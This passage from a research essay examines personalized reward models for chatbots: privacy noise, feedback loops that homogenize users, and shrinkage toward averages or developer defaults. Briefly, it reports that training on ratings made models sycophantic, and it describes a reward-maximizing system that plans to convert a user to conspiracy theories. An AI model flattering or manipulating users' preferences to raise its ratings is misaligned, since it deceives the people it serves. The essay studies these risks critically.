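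Recommender systems are the closest comparison, and the results conflict. *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Recommendation Accuracy and Popularity Bias* (Müllner, Lex and colleagues, 2024) found that private training pushed recommendations toward popular items, especially for users who prefer unpopular ones. *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* (2025) found that stricter privacy reduced this bias, although users with niche tastes still got the most skewed recommendations. Very heavy noise may reduce the bias only by making recommendations more random, which wouldn't serve anyone better.

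### Private reward models and possible repairs

Zhang and colleagues trained a private, pooled reward model. Their method removes outliers first so that it can add less noise. In each round, it compares the changes to the model that different users' answers would produce. It drops any user whose change is close to those of fewer than half the sampled users, and always keeps any user whose change is close to those of at least two-thirds. The mathematical analysis assumes that everyone shares true preferences, so an outlier is just a user with unrepresentative data. If preferences differ, the method would probably drop atypical users first, though Zhang and colleagues report no results by type of user.

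Privacy also worsened results on average. On Reddit summaries, with 1,800 users giving 50 answers each, training with the private reward model at ε = 8 produced summaries that beat the original model's 63% of the time. At ε = 3 this fell to 39%, so preference training made the summaries worse.

Giving minority users extra weight is a common remedy when privacy isn't required, but it is hard to combine with a cap. A user who counts five times can change the total by five times as much, so the noise has to be five times larger to hide that change. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) proposes a separate cap for each group, which requires knowing each user's group. Another method scales everyone's changes by the same factor instead of clipping only the large ones, but Demelius and colleagues found that it did not reliably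 reduce the gaps.

*Multi-Task Differential Privacy Under Distribution Skew* (Krichene, Jain and colleagues, 2023) divides each user's limited influence among several tasks and adjusts the weights for tasks with little data. This improved results on recommendation data with many small tasks. A reward model might do something similar by letting a user influence rare components more and common ones less, but this only helps if the system can identify which components are rare.

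### Why rare cases require memorization

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that some loss on rare cases is unavoidable. He considers data drawn from many small subpopulations, some of which appear only once in the training set. A single example may belong to a group that will turn up again, or to one so rare that it hardly matters. The model can't distinguish the two, so it has to learn both to do well on the first kind.

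Learning such an example means memorizing it, in the sense that a model trained on it gets it right but probably would not have otherwise. Feldman considers 50,000 types of case, where the frequency of the i-th most common type is proportional to 1/i. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only one of their type, and failing to fit them would raise the error rate by about 7 percentage points.

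Differential privacy restricts this kind of learning. Suppose that, without one user's data, a model would have a 5% chance of getting that user's unusual preference right. With ε = 1, including the data can raise the chance to at most about 14%. With ε = 8, the formula allows any chance up to 100%. Feldman's argument therefore applies mainly to strong privacy guarantees. At weaker ones, the losses come from clipping and noise in particular training methods.

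### Keeping noise out of a user's own weights

These limits apply to what a model reveals to other people. A personalized model also produces results that only the user sees, and there is no reason to hide a user's tastes from that user. Under joint differential privacy, as *Private Alternating Least Squares* (2021) explains for recommender systems, any information that passes from one user to others must be differentially private, but each user's own results may make full use of that user's data.

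*Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning* (2022) describes a simple approach called the billboard model. A server publishes a differentially private result, and each user privately combines it with their own data. In a low-rank reward model, the published result would be the shared components, and each user would fit their own weights without added noise.

In *Private Model Personalization Revisited*, Snedeker, Zhou and Bassily (2025) work this out for models that predict numbers. In each round, users fit their weights to the current components, then calculate how the components should change. The server clips these changes, averages them and adds noise. After the last round, each user fits final weights to data not used to train the components. With k components and m examples per user, fitting the weights adds an error of about k/m. This error doesn't depend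 on ε, so stronger privacy doesn't increase it.

The noise still affects the components. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor that grows when users rely on some components much more than others, it adds an error of at most about

k × (d / (nεa))²

where n is the number of users and d is how many numbers describe each response. The average squared weight that users put on the least-used component is a. If a few users put a weight of 1 on that component and everyone else puts 0, then na is the number of people with the taste. Reducing that number from half of all users to 1% makes the limit at least 2,500 times larger. This is an upper limit, so actual errors could be much smaller, and it applies to squared error. Snedeker and colleagues say that efficient private methods for the logistic loss, which Bradley–Terry models use, are still an open problem.

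Differential privacy is likely to affect some parts of the population prior more than others. If a company caps each user's contribution at 1 and adds noise of 10 to the total for 10,000 users, the noise shifts the estimated population mean by only about 0.001, but it can easily hide a separate cluster of 10 users. Clipping can also make users look more alike than they are. If tastes have a true variance of 1 and the company clips them at ±1, the measured variance falls to about 0.52. In the running example with σ² = 4, this would reduce the weight on a four-answer user's own data from 0.5 to 0.34. The company could avoid this by correcting for the clipping.

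A user's own weights can therefore be free of noise and still give poor predictions. If noise has kept the shared components from capturing a rare taste, no choice of weights can express it, and a separate model for that user would need far more answers than most people give.

### What federated learning leaves exposed

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, used federated learning, in which users' data stay on their own devices and only changes to the model go to a server. Federated learning alone does not provide differential privacy, since the changes can still reveal a lot about the data, and their method did not add it. But the method shows how a shared model can disadvantage a minority even without the noise that differential privacy adds.

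In a simulation of 40 users in four groups with different tastes, a shared reward model was trained and then adapted to each user. With equal groups, accuracy after 10 steps of adaptation was 93.5%. With two groups of 15 and two of 5, it was 61.8%, because the shared model had become so confident in the majority's preferences that 10 steps could not reverse that confidence. Sampling the groups equally during shared training raised accuracy to 92.4%, and doubling the length of ordinary training raised it to 90.6%.

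Both remedies would require more noise under differential privacy. Under equal sampling, users in the small groups took part about 2.5 times as often as the others, so their influence would be harder to hide. Longer training also requires more noise per round.

Koo and colleagues' federated version of variational preference learning exposes more about each user. Each user's device computes a hidden vector from the user's answers. This vector could stay private and free of noise, but the method sends its average and variance, 64 numbers in total, to the server, which passes them to other users' devices as part of their prior. This helps users find others with similar tastes but also gives strangers a summary of each user's preferences. Adding enough noise to hide one person's vector would make it useless to others. A private version would therefore have to share averages over many users, which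 would again make small groups hard to detect.

Even joint differential privacy leaves some information exposed. In Snedeker and colleagues' algorithm, the server receives each user's changes before it adds the noise, so users have to trust whoever runs the server. The guarantee also assumes that no one else sees a user's personalized results. Someone who posts a chatbot's reply online may reveal the tastes that shaped it, and a reply written for an unusual user is likely to reveal more than one for a typical user.

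## Feedback loops between personalized models and the people who use them

The calculations so far assume that people's preferences are fixed and that the model doesn't affect their answers. Both assumptions can fail once a company retrains a personalized model on its users' responses. The model chooses what to show each person using an estimate of their preferences that is shrunk toward the population average. The person can respond only to what the model shows them, and may also come to like it. People therefore appear more alike in these responses than they did in the previous training data, and the next model's estimates shrink further.

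This can happen without anyone's preferences changing. A user who likes brief replies but only sees detailed ones cannot show that preference, and the company may mistake continued use for approval. The data are then biased, but the user will still choose brief replies when given a real choice. The user may also get used to detailed replies and start to prefer them, in which case offering brief replies would reveal only the new preference.

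### An illustration of shrinkage that strengthens itself

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people differ in one taste, and the spread between them, τ², starts at 1. In each round the model collects new answers from everyone, and the noise in each person's average has a variance of 1. The own-data weight ω is then 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so a person at distance d from the population mean gets, on average, a response at distance 0.5d. If people move 20% of the way toward what they are served, the person's new distance is

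0.8d + 0.2 × 0.5d = 0.9d

Everyone is now 10% closer to the mean, so the spread falls to 0.9² = 0.81. The noise is still 1, so ω falls to 0.81/1.81, or about 0.45. After another round, the spread is 0.64 and ω is 0.39. Lowering ω each time is the correct statistical response to people becoming more alike, but it also strengthens the next round's pull toward the mean.

If the company keeps every answer and averages each person's whole history, the noise after t rounds is only 1/t. The older answers also date from before the person's tastes moved, so they keep the estimate closer to where the person started.

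| Rounds completed | Spread, latest answers only | ω | Spread, full history | ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.87 |

With a full history, the spread settles at a little under half its original value. Lower noise alone would only slow the decline. If the noise fell in the same way but the answers always reflected people's current tastes, the spread would still fall to 0.29 after ten rounds and 0.10 after twenty.

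Biased data have a milder effect in the same example. Suppose nobody's tastes change, but each recorded answer lies 20% of the way from the person's true preference to what the model served. The apparent spread again falls to 0.81 after one round, but it levels off at about 0.77, with ω at 0.43, because each new answer still depends mostly on the person's true preference. The example leaves out other influences on people's tastes, such as friends and books, and the small random changes caused by noise in the estimates.

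### Recommender systems that learn from their own influence

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) gave an early demonstration of the biased-data loop in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They simulated communities of 100 users whose preferences never changed. In each round, every user picked one item from a ranked list. Users knew almost exactly how much they would enjoy each item, but they also favored items near the top, so the tenth item got about a sixth of the weight of the first.

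Four of the ranking systems learned from users' behavior. One recommended popular items, and another used matrix factorization, which resembles a low-rank reward model. For comparison, a fifth system ranked items at random, and an ideal system ranked them by each user's true preferences. Users with similar tastes should pick many of the same items, so Chaney and colleagues measured how far the overlap between similar users' choices exceeded the overlap under the ideal system.

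When the systems trained only once, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained in every round, the overlap kept growing past the ideal level in all but the random system, with no matching gain in how much users enjoyed their items. The users who benefited least from the recommendations tended to be those whose behavior had become most like their nearest neighbor's. Chaney and colleagues suggest that users whose tastes a low-dimensional model captures poorly may suffer most.

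A person's choices can also narrow without everyone's choices converging. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulated similar loops starting from real consumption data. Each person's choices became less diverse over time with every recommender and every dataset, but how similar users became to one another depended on the recommender.

### Writing with AI suggestions

Language models can pull people toward a common style even before any retraining. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) measured this in 118 people from India and the United States. Each participant wrote four short texts on topics such as a favorite food or festival, and about half of the participants got autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. The most common suggestions for food and festivals included pizza, sushi and Christmas.

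With the model's suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like Americans, even when describing their own food and festivals. About 53% of their text came from the model, compared with 42% for the Americans. The Indian participants also edited the suggestions more often and saved less time per accepted suggestion. In a preliminary check, the model switched to Indian suggestions once the text contained Indian context. "My favorite food is" contains no such context, so the first suggestion after it comes from the model's prior.

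This experiment covers only one step of the loop, how the model's suggestions affect what people write. It lasted a single session, the model did not learn from the essays, and a person who accepts "pizza" may still prefer biryani. The effect also depends on how people use the model. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) found that AI help improved student essays but made their structure more alike, and that a different prompt to the same model could make the essays more varied instead.

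Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, modeled the whole loop mathematically, with a personalized model for each author. Each author has a preferred style that never changes, but conforms to the model with strength λ. The model learns from a mixture of the author's own writing, with weight ρ, and everyone's writing, with weight 1 − ρ. If λ is the same for everyone, then in the long run

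difference between two authors' styles = (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ) × difference between their preferred styles

When λ = 0.5, authors keep half of their original differences at ρ = 0, three-quarters at ρ = 2/3, and all of them at ρ = 1. In simulations with 100 authors, raising ρ from 0 to 1 tripled a measure of stylistic diversity, from 0.057 to 0.171.

In this model, the differences disappear only if authors conform completely, because otherwise their preferred styles keep pulling them back. People in the earlier illustration have no such preferred styles. The weight ρ is also fixed, whereas a model that estimates ω from the data would lower ω as people became more alike. Thejaswi and colleagues add that an author who conforms also makes everyone else less distinctive. If authors value being distinctive, each may reasonably conform more than would be best for the group.

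### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that the loop could fix a whole population's beliefs in place. In their mathematical model, many users and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. The system learns from the users' beliefs and reports the result back to them. Users treat this as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the system, so they count the same evidence twice. The population becomes confident in a false answer if

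number of users × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is the weight the system gives to each user's belief and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the system's, with 1 meaning full trust. With 100 users, any weights above 0.1 are enough.

Qiu and colleagues think personalization would only replace one large echo chamber with a small one for each user. But by their formula, a single user with a fully separate AI system risks an echo chamber only if λ₁ × λ₂ exceeds 1, which requires at least one side to give more weight to the other's belief than to its own. Personalized models that borrow from other users fall between this case and a single model shared by everyone. The formula concerns questions with a true answer, so it applies only loosely to tastes.

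They then used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority that could read all their opinions. On each of four topics taken from a Reddit debating forum, opinions converged near one extreme. Real people might converge more slowly, if at all. In the PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues found that users simulated by GPT-4o were far more alike than the people they imitated.

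Qiu and colleagues also studied real users, analyzing about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. Among concepts related to morals, politics or religion, diversity fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward when each of three new model versions arrived, as would be expected from a feedback loop. When they followed heavy users individually, the effects on all six measures of diversity were in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant.

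Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage, because something else may have changed at the same time as the models. They measured which concepts people mentioned, but people can discuss fewer subjects without changing their views. The models they studied were not personalized.

### Personalized assistants over time

The most direct experiment on personalized assistants lasted only five days. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk to an AI system about their relationships once a day. The system either remembered earlier conversations, used a summary of a detailed survey the person had filled in, or had no personal information.

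Most changes came from repeated use. In all three groups, people felt closer to the system over time and became more willing to act on its advice. If people's preferences shift toward what they are served, this growing willingness might speed up the shift. People whose assistant remembered them also increased their self-disclosure faster than the control group did, which would give a personalized model more data about them and let it rely less on the population average. Akbulut and colleagues did not measure whether users' preferences became more alike.

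Over a longer period, people's broad preferences seem fairly stable. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues found that the share of returning participants who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32% in two years. Yet 92% agreed that their original description of how an AI system should behave still reflected their preferences. This is evidence against rapid change of the kind in the illustration, but only weak evidence against small changes. People may readily endorse a statement they once wrote, and 47% edited theirs when given the chance, mostly in minor ways.

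The same experiment found that training on people's ratings made the models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree, and that participants gave sycophantic conversations higher ratings. A model that learns from such ratings could entrench a user's existing views even if its estimate of the user's tastes stayed accurate.

### Loops that drive people apart

If different groups teach different models, feedback can also increase the differences between people. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback. One model in each pair learned from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican audience. The researchers then asked both models 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ most. The two models gave different answers to between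 12% and 41% of the questions, depending on the type of model.

The idea that audiences sort themselves along political lines is based on an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, in which Republicans were more likely to choose Grok and Democrats to choose Claude. Törnberg and colleagues combined this finding with their training results in a simulation of 5,000 users and four models. Small initial differences between the models attracted different audiences, whose feedback pushed the models further apart. But they did not test whether real users would respond to the differences their training had created.

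A single personalized model could produce a similar split. When the researchers trained one model on feedback labeled with the user's party, naming the party changed its answers to 19–24% of questions, though the label hardly changed another model's answers. Shrinkage toward a group's mean would also have this effect, since it pulls members of each group together without closing the gap between groups. A population can therefore polarize while people with unusual views within each group become more like the rest of their group.

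Pooling feedback counteracts the split. In a small test with one run per setting, replacing each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole population cut disagreement between the paired models from 32% of questions to 4%. But a shared target also brings back the pull toward the overall average, and Törnberg and colleagues note that someone still has to decide whose preferences define that target.

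### Measuring error when preferences change

Earlier sections defined error as the distance between an estimate and a person's true preference. In the illustration, this definition makes a harmful loop look like progress. With only the latest answers, the average squared error falls from 0.50 to 0.04 over ten rounds because people's preferences have moved toward the model's estimates. The error measured against their original preferences rises from 0.50 to about 0.99.

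*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines which preferences should count. In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob would at first rate being shown the theories at −100, but at +100 once he believed them. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

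Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out uninterested. But if he already believes the theories, the system will keep him believing them, and will pull him back if he starts to doubt. Regular retraining may not help, because Bob will keep asking for the same material. A personalized model that keeps a user's full history has a milder version of this problem. Old answers protect the user from being pulled toward the average, but they also make the model slower to adjust when the user's preferences really change.

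Another possible standard is how a person's preferences would have developed without the AI system. This standard allows people to change but treats any change caused by the system as suspect, including changes people want from a tutor or therapist. Carroll and colleagues also propose accepting a system's behavior only if every version of the person that could result would prefer it to the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes this test. They compare eight standards and conclude that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

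### Learning from choices the model did not shape

Biased data are easier to deal with, because users still have their original preferences. Besides active questioning, a company can explore by occasionally serving responses that the model would not have chosen, which can reveal tastes that the model has wrongly ruled out.

The company can then weight users' reactions to correct for how often the system showed each kind of reply. If the system shows a user brief replies only one time in twenty, each reaction to a brief reply counts twenty times. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could both reduce homogenization and increase users' enjoyment. But the estimates become noisier when a few reactions count so heavily, and weighting cannot recover reactions to something the system never shows.

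Retraining on more of the same kind of data does not reliably correct a model. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study models that change the behavior they predict and receive outcome data only for the cases they accept. They show that retraining on those outcomes alone can move the model toward a wrong solution and may never reach a stable one. Their modified training objective keeps the result within a limited distance of the correct solution.

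Even a small amount of information that is independent of the model can help. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that, with suitable regularization, retraining can recover the part of people's behavior that does not depend on the model, even when the model's influence is much stronger. For a chatbot, such information might come from what a user wrote before using it or from choices the user makes elsewhere.

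If the model has already changed someone's tastes, though, choices they make without it today will reflect the change. Detecting this requires a record of their earlier preferences or a comparison group. A company could randomly give some users a non-personalized model, as Akbulut and colleagues did, and check after several months whether preferences had become more alike in one group than in the other. This would measure the effect of personalization, but not any influence that both models share.

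## Pulling users toward a developer default or toward the population average

Shrinkage moves an estimate toward a target, by an amount that depends on the own-data weight ω. So far, the target has usually been the average of a population or group, but a company can also choose one, such as how it wants its chatbot to treat someone it knows nothing about. Under a developer default like this, users can count as unusual even if many others share their tastes, because shrinkage distorts estimates most for people who are far from the target.

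### Ten users and three targets

Suppose nine users have a true preference of 0 and a tenth has a true preference of 10. The company measures every preference without noise but still moves each estimate halfway to the target, so ω = 0.5. The table shows the squared errors.

| Target | Each of the nine | Tenth user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population mean, 1 | 0.25 | 20.25 | 22.5 |
| Midpoint of the range, 5 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 62.5 |
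| Developer default, 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

For N users, the total is

(1 − ω)² × N × (τ² + b²)

where τ² is the spread between people (9 in this example) and b is the distance from the target to the population mean. The total is therefore lowest when the target is the mean. The midpoint nearly triples the total but has the smallest worst error. A default of 0 costs only slightly more than the mean in total, but the tenth user bears all of it. If the company set the default at 10, the nine would be the unusual ones, with an error of 25 each.

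The ranking also depends on squaring the errors. If the company adds up plain distances instead, the default of 0 has the lowest total, at 5, compared with 9 for the mean and 25 for the midpoint.

When answers are noisy, the best ω depends on the target, because people differ more from a target far from the mean. The formula becomes ω = (τ² + b²)/(τ² + b² + v), where v is the noise variance of a person's own average. The next table shows expected squared errors with v set to 9, which makes 0.5 the best weight when the target is the population mean.

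| Target | ω | Each of the nine | Tenth user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 | 9 | 90 |
| Population mean, 1 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 45 |
| Midpoint, 5 | 0.74 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 66.2 |
| Default, 0 | 0.53 | 2.5 | 24.9 | 47.4 |
| Default, 10 | 0.91 | 8.3 | 7.4 | 81.8 |

Shrinking toward any of the targets gives a lower total than not shrinking, and shrinking toward the midpoint or the default of 10 improves every user's estimate. Those two targets are so far from most users that the formula applies little shrinkage, which limits both the harm and the benefit. If the company instead fixes ω by policy, the formula no longer limits the harm. With a default of 10 and ω fixed at 0.5, the total would be 247.5.

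The midpoint depends entirely on the two most extreme users, so it is less attractive than it looks here. If the tenth user were at 20 instead of 10, the midpoint would move from 5 to 10, but the mean only from 1 to 2.

### Targets inside existing methods

P-RLHF, the method that learns a list of numbers for each user's ID, has a target learned from everybody. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, describe each user with a generic list of numbers plus a personal offset. New users get the generic list alone. The version for reward models minimizes

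−[α × log P(choice | this user) + (1 − α) × log P(choice | generic user)]

averaged over everyone's preference pairs. The first term rewards the model for predicting a choice when it knows who made it, and the second for predicting the same choice when it doesn't. With α = 1 the generic term disappears, and with α = 0 the model learns nothing about individuals.

Li and colleagues suggest that the generic part can represent what users have in common on topics such as factuality and safety. But the second term is the ordinary pooled loss, so the generic user also reflects the majority's tastes in style. They prove that a pooled model's prediction is further from a minority's true preferences than from a majority's, and that the distance grows with the majority's size. For example, suppose 80% of people choose response A nine times in ten and the other 20% choose it one time in ten. The pooled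 prediction is 74%, which is 16 points too low for the majority and 64 points too high for the minority.

Neither term directly penalizes a large offset. The pull is indirect, because training on a few answers tends not to move a user far from the generic list, and all users share the rest of the model. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, P-RLHF predicted 57% of the choices of User 8, the simulated dissenter. The pooled model predicted 35%, and a model trained on User 8 alone predicted 71%. Varying α would show how much of the remaining gap between P-RLHF and the individual model comes from the generic term.

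A pretrained reward model can act as a developer's target in a low-rank method. In LoRe, Bose and colleagues compute every component from the 4,096 numbers that such a model uses to represent a response, and they keep those numbers frozen in their experiments. This restricts what the components can express but doesn't pull them toward the pretrained model's scores. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) comes closer to a pull because it starts from the parameters of an initial reward model and gives each user a change built from shared parts. A user whose change is zero keeps the initial model.

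Even a starting point can keep estimates close to the population average if training is short. Dong and colleagues trained a pooled model further on 300 preference pairs from a new simulated user, for one pass. Its accuracy was 72%, close to the pooled model's 74%, while models trained on users' full data reached 85%.

### The pull of the reference model

Another pull comes after the reward model is finished, when the company trains the chatbot. Training usually maximizes the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new chatbot and a reference model, which is normally the chatbot as it was before this step. Both Li and colleagues and Bose and colleagues give the solution:

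P(response) ∝ P_ref(response) × e^(reward/β)

The reference model acts as a prior and the reward as evidence. Suppose the reference model gives detailed replies 90% of the time and brief ones 10%, and a user's reward for brief replies is 2 points higher. With β = 1, the odds of a brief reply are (1/9) × e², or about 0.82, so this user gets one only 45% of the time. The share rises to 86% with β = 0.5 and falls to 23% with β = 2. A user who prefers detail by the same 2 points gets a detailed reply more than 98% of the time with β = 1.

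The first user gets worse service even though the reward model predicts both users' tastes perfectly. Collecting more answers doesn't help, because β doesn't depend on how much the company knows about a user. The two pulls can also add up. If shrinkage toward a population that prefers detail by 1 point first cuts this user's 2-point preference for brevity to 0.5 points, the chance of a brief reply falls from 45% to 15%.

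### What training on preferences does to safety

Companies have good reason to keep a chatbot near its reference model, because training on preferences can damage unrelated abilities. Dong and colleagues started with a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning, then trained it further on individual users' choices. They report that this lowered safety and reasoning scores by up to 20%.

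The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Before the extra training, the model scored 92% on safety and 84% on reasoning. P-SOUPS is a dataset of six simulated users with opposing tastes in expertise, informativeness and style.

| Extra training data | Safety, individual | Safety, pooled | Reasoning, individual | Reasoning, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 93% | 87% | 84% | 83% |
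| Personal-LLM | 88% | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| P-SOUPS | 82% | 70% | 77% | 58% |

The individual models lost at most 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning, while the pooled models, trained on everyone's choices together, lost up to 22 and 26. In these averages, the individual models lost 20 points only on ordinary chat quality, on P-SOUPS. The losses therefore seem to come from further training on narrow preference data, and personalization reduced them. Conflicting answers may have increased the losses for the pooled model, which predicted only 49% of choices on P-SOUPS and still lost much of its skill at recognizing safe responses.

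This strengthens the case for a developer default in one respect. A company worried about safety that pulled individual estimates toward the average user would have moved them toward the model with the lower safety score. The original reward model contained information about safety that users' answers about style could not replace. But Dong and colleagues did not test whether a penalty for moving away from the original model would have preserved its safety scores, or how much it would have disadvantaged users with unusual tastes.

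Hannah Rose Kirk and three co-authors argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024 that personalization should take place within limits set by society, an argument that doesn't depend on test scores. A reward model can correctly learn that someone wants help harming a neighbor, and learning that person's wishes more accurately doesn't protect the neighbor. Dong and colleagues also warn of filter bubbles and political polarization, where responses that suit each user may have bad effects on everyone collectively. These are reasons to limit some behavior, but not to pull every user toward a company's own taste in length or humor.

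### Fixed limits and defaults that users can change

The companies' published rules make a similar distinction. OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a small set of rules cannot be overridden, while a larger set of defaults can. A model should refuse to help make a bomb whatever the user says, but should generally agree to insult a user who asks for a roast, despite a default against abuse. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls the fixed rules root-level and divides the defaults into user-level ones and guidelines.

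OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and announced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous version and found the hierarchy basically unchanged. Users can explicitly override user-level principles. Guidelines are weaker, and implicit evidence of what a user wants can also override them.

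The three levels correspond roughly to different values of ω, although the Model Spec contains no weights. A root-level rule keeps ω at 0 however much evidence there is about the user. A user-level default also starts at 0 but jumps to 1 when the user gives a clear instruction. A guideline behaves most like ordinary shrinkage, since hints from earlier conversations can gradually outweigh it.

For a user with unusual tastes, overriding a developer default can be much faster than giving enough answers to outweigh a population prior. In the earlier calculations, a user three standard deviations from the mean needed 20 answers to bring the pull below half a standard deviation. A single instruction to keep replies short could achieve as much, but the user has to notice the default and be able to describe what they would prefer.

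The 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives users control over more of a model's behavior. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules so that style would depend more on users' preferences. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes new guidance on how models should use conversations and memories to understand those preferences. According to Mowshowitz, models should adapt to this history without overgeneralizing from it or letting it override the details of a request.

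A model has to answer a new user in some style, so removing a written style rule still leaves a default. If OpenAI doesn't specify the style, training will determine it, perhaps from the average preferences of the people who rated responses. According to KIberblick, OpenAI also acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully follow the document. The written default can therefore differ from the behavior of the reference model, which is what users are actually pulled toward.

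Anthropic sets similar limits but relies more on judgment. In January 2026 it announced a new constitution for its model Claude, with "hard constraints" that prohibit some especially high-stakes behavior. For most other situations, the company prefers to explain its reasons and have Claude apply broad principles, because rigid rules can work badly in cases nobody anticipated. This leaves more room to adapt to an unusual user but makes it harder to predict how much evidence Claude would need to do so.

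### Who sets the target, and who can move it

A developer default can reflect the views of very few people. Dong and colleagues object that a relatively small group of researchers and organizations decides what AI systems should be trained toward. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, add that companies have little independent guidance for writing model specs. A company's interests can also differ from its users' interests. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany reads the constitution as generally giving Anthropic's interests precedence over those of users.

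In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell of Anthropic accepts that people disagree about ethics but thinks they share many values across cultures, such as wanting to be respected and not manipulated. Where she is right, a developer default and a population average are nearly the same, and pulling users toward either changes little for them. But people who all want respect can still disagree about whether a blunt answer shows it. Her point therefore applies much better to broad principles than to the tastes that personalized reward models try to learn.

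The problem with the population average is that it describes only the people who supplied the data. Dong and colleagues cite earlier research finding that standard training on human feedback favors the views of Western, highly educated people, although most users of language models live outside the United States. Averaging over answers also gives more weight to people who answer more often. If the tenth user in the example gave nine answers and the others one each, the average across answers would be 5, while the average across people would still be 1. A company can correct for this by counting each person equally, but that doesn't account for people who never answered.

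Both targets also move over time. A population average changes when new users arrive or when a model influences the people it learns from. A default changes when the company rewrites its rules or retrains the reference model. These changes affect users with few answers most, because a person's estimate moves by (1 − ω) times as much as the target. If a user has ω = 0.2, their estimate moves by 80% of the change in the target, even if they have given no new answers.

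The line between fixed limits and defaults can also move. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's 2026 revision moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level, although this may make little practical difference. He also objects to OpenAI classing the sections it removed on loving humanity and being curious as style guidance, because he doesn't consider them matters of style. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, he points out that Anthropic expects its document to change but does not say who must approve the changes.

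Publication gives the developer default one advantage, because outsiders can compare two versions of the document, as Mowshowitz did, and argue about what changed. A population average inside a reward model can shift at every retraining without outsiders knowing, and perhaps without anyone at the company having decided to change it.

### When shrinking toward a chosen target backfires

Stein's theorem allows any target that doesn't depend on the noise in the data. A company that chose a target for each user after looking at that user's answers would violate this condition. *Reversing the Stein Effect* (Perlman and Chaudhuri, 2012) shows that choosing the target from the data can make estimates worse than no shrinkage at all.

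The ship has drifted at random for three days, and its crew wants to send a probe as close as possible to a space station whose location they have lost. The best simple guess for the station's location is the ship's present position. One officer proposes using the James–Stein estimator to move this guess toward some other point, and each of the 400 crew members suggests their home planet as that point. The planets are spread symmetrically around the ship. Perlman and Chaudhuri prove that, in this case, moving the guess toward a randomly chosen planet is more likely to take it farther from the station than closer to it.

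A one-dimensional version shows why the average error rises. Suppose an estimate is off by e, and a randomly chosen target moves it by m, with equal chances of moving it up or down. The average squared error becomes

½(e + m)² + ½(e − m)² = e² + m²

so the move adds m² whatever the true value is. In many dimensions a random move is even less likely to go the right way. Under some further conditions, the chance that shrinkage does harm approaches 100% as the number of dimensions grows.

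This reverse Stein effect is consistent with Stein's theorem, in which the target is fixed while the measurements vary around the truth. In the story, the possible targets are centered on the measurement, so they share its error and provide no information about where the truth lies.

An ordinary population mean is fairly safe from this effect. It comes from the data, but one user's answers barely influence it when there are thousands of others, and a version of the James–Stein formula allows for using the mean. A developer default written before the user arrives is also safe in this respect, because it is independent of that user's noise. However, Perlman and Chaudhuri point out that protection against a badly placed target also requires a weight that adapts to the data. A constant amount of shrinkage, such as the fixed ω of 0.5 in the ten-user example, doesn't provide that protection.

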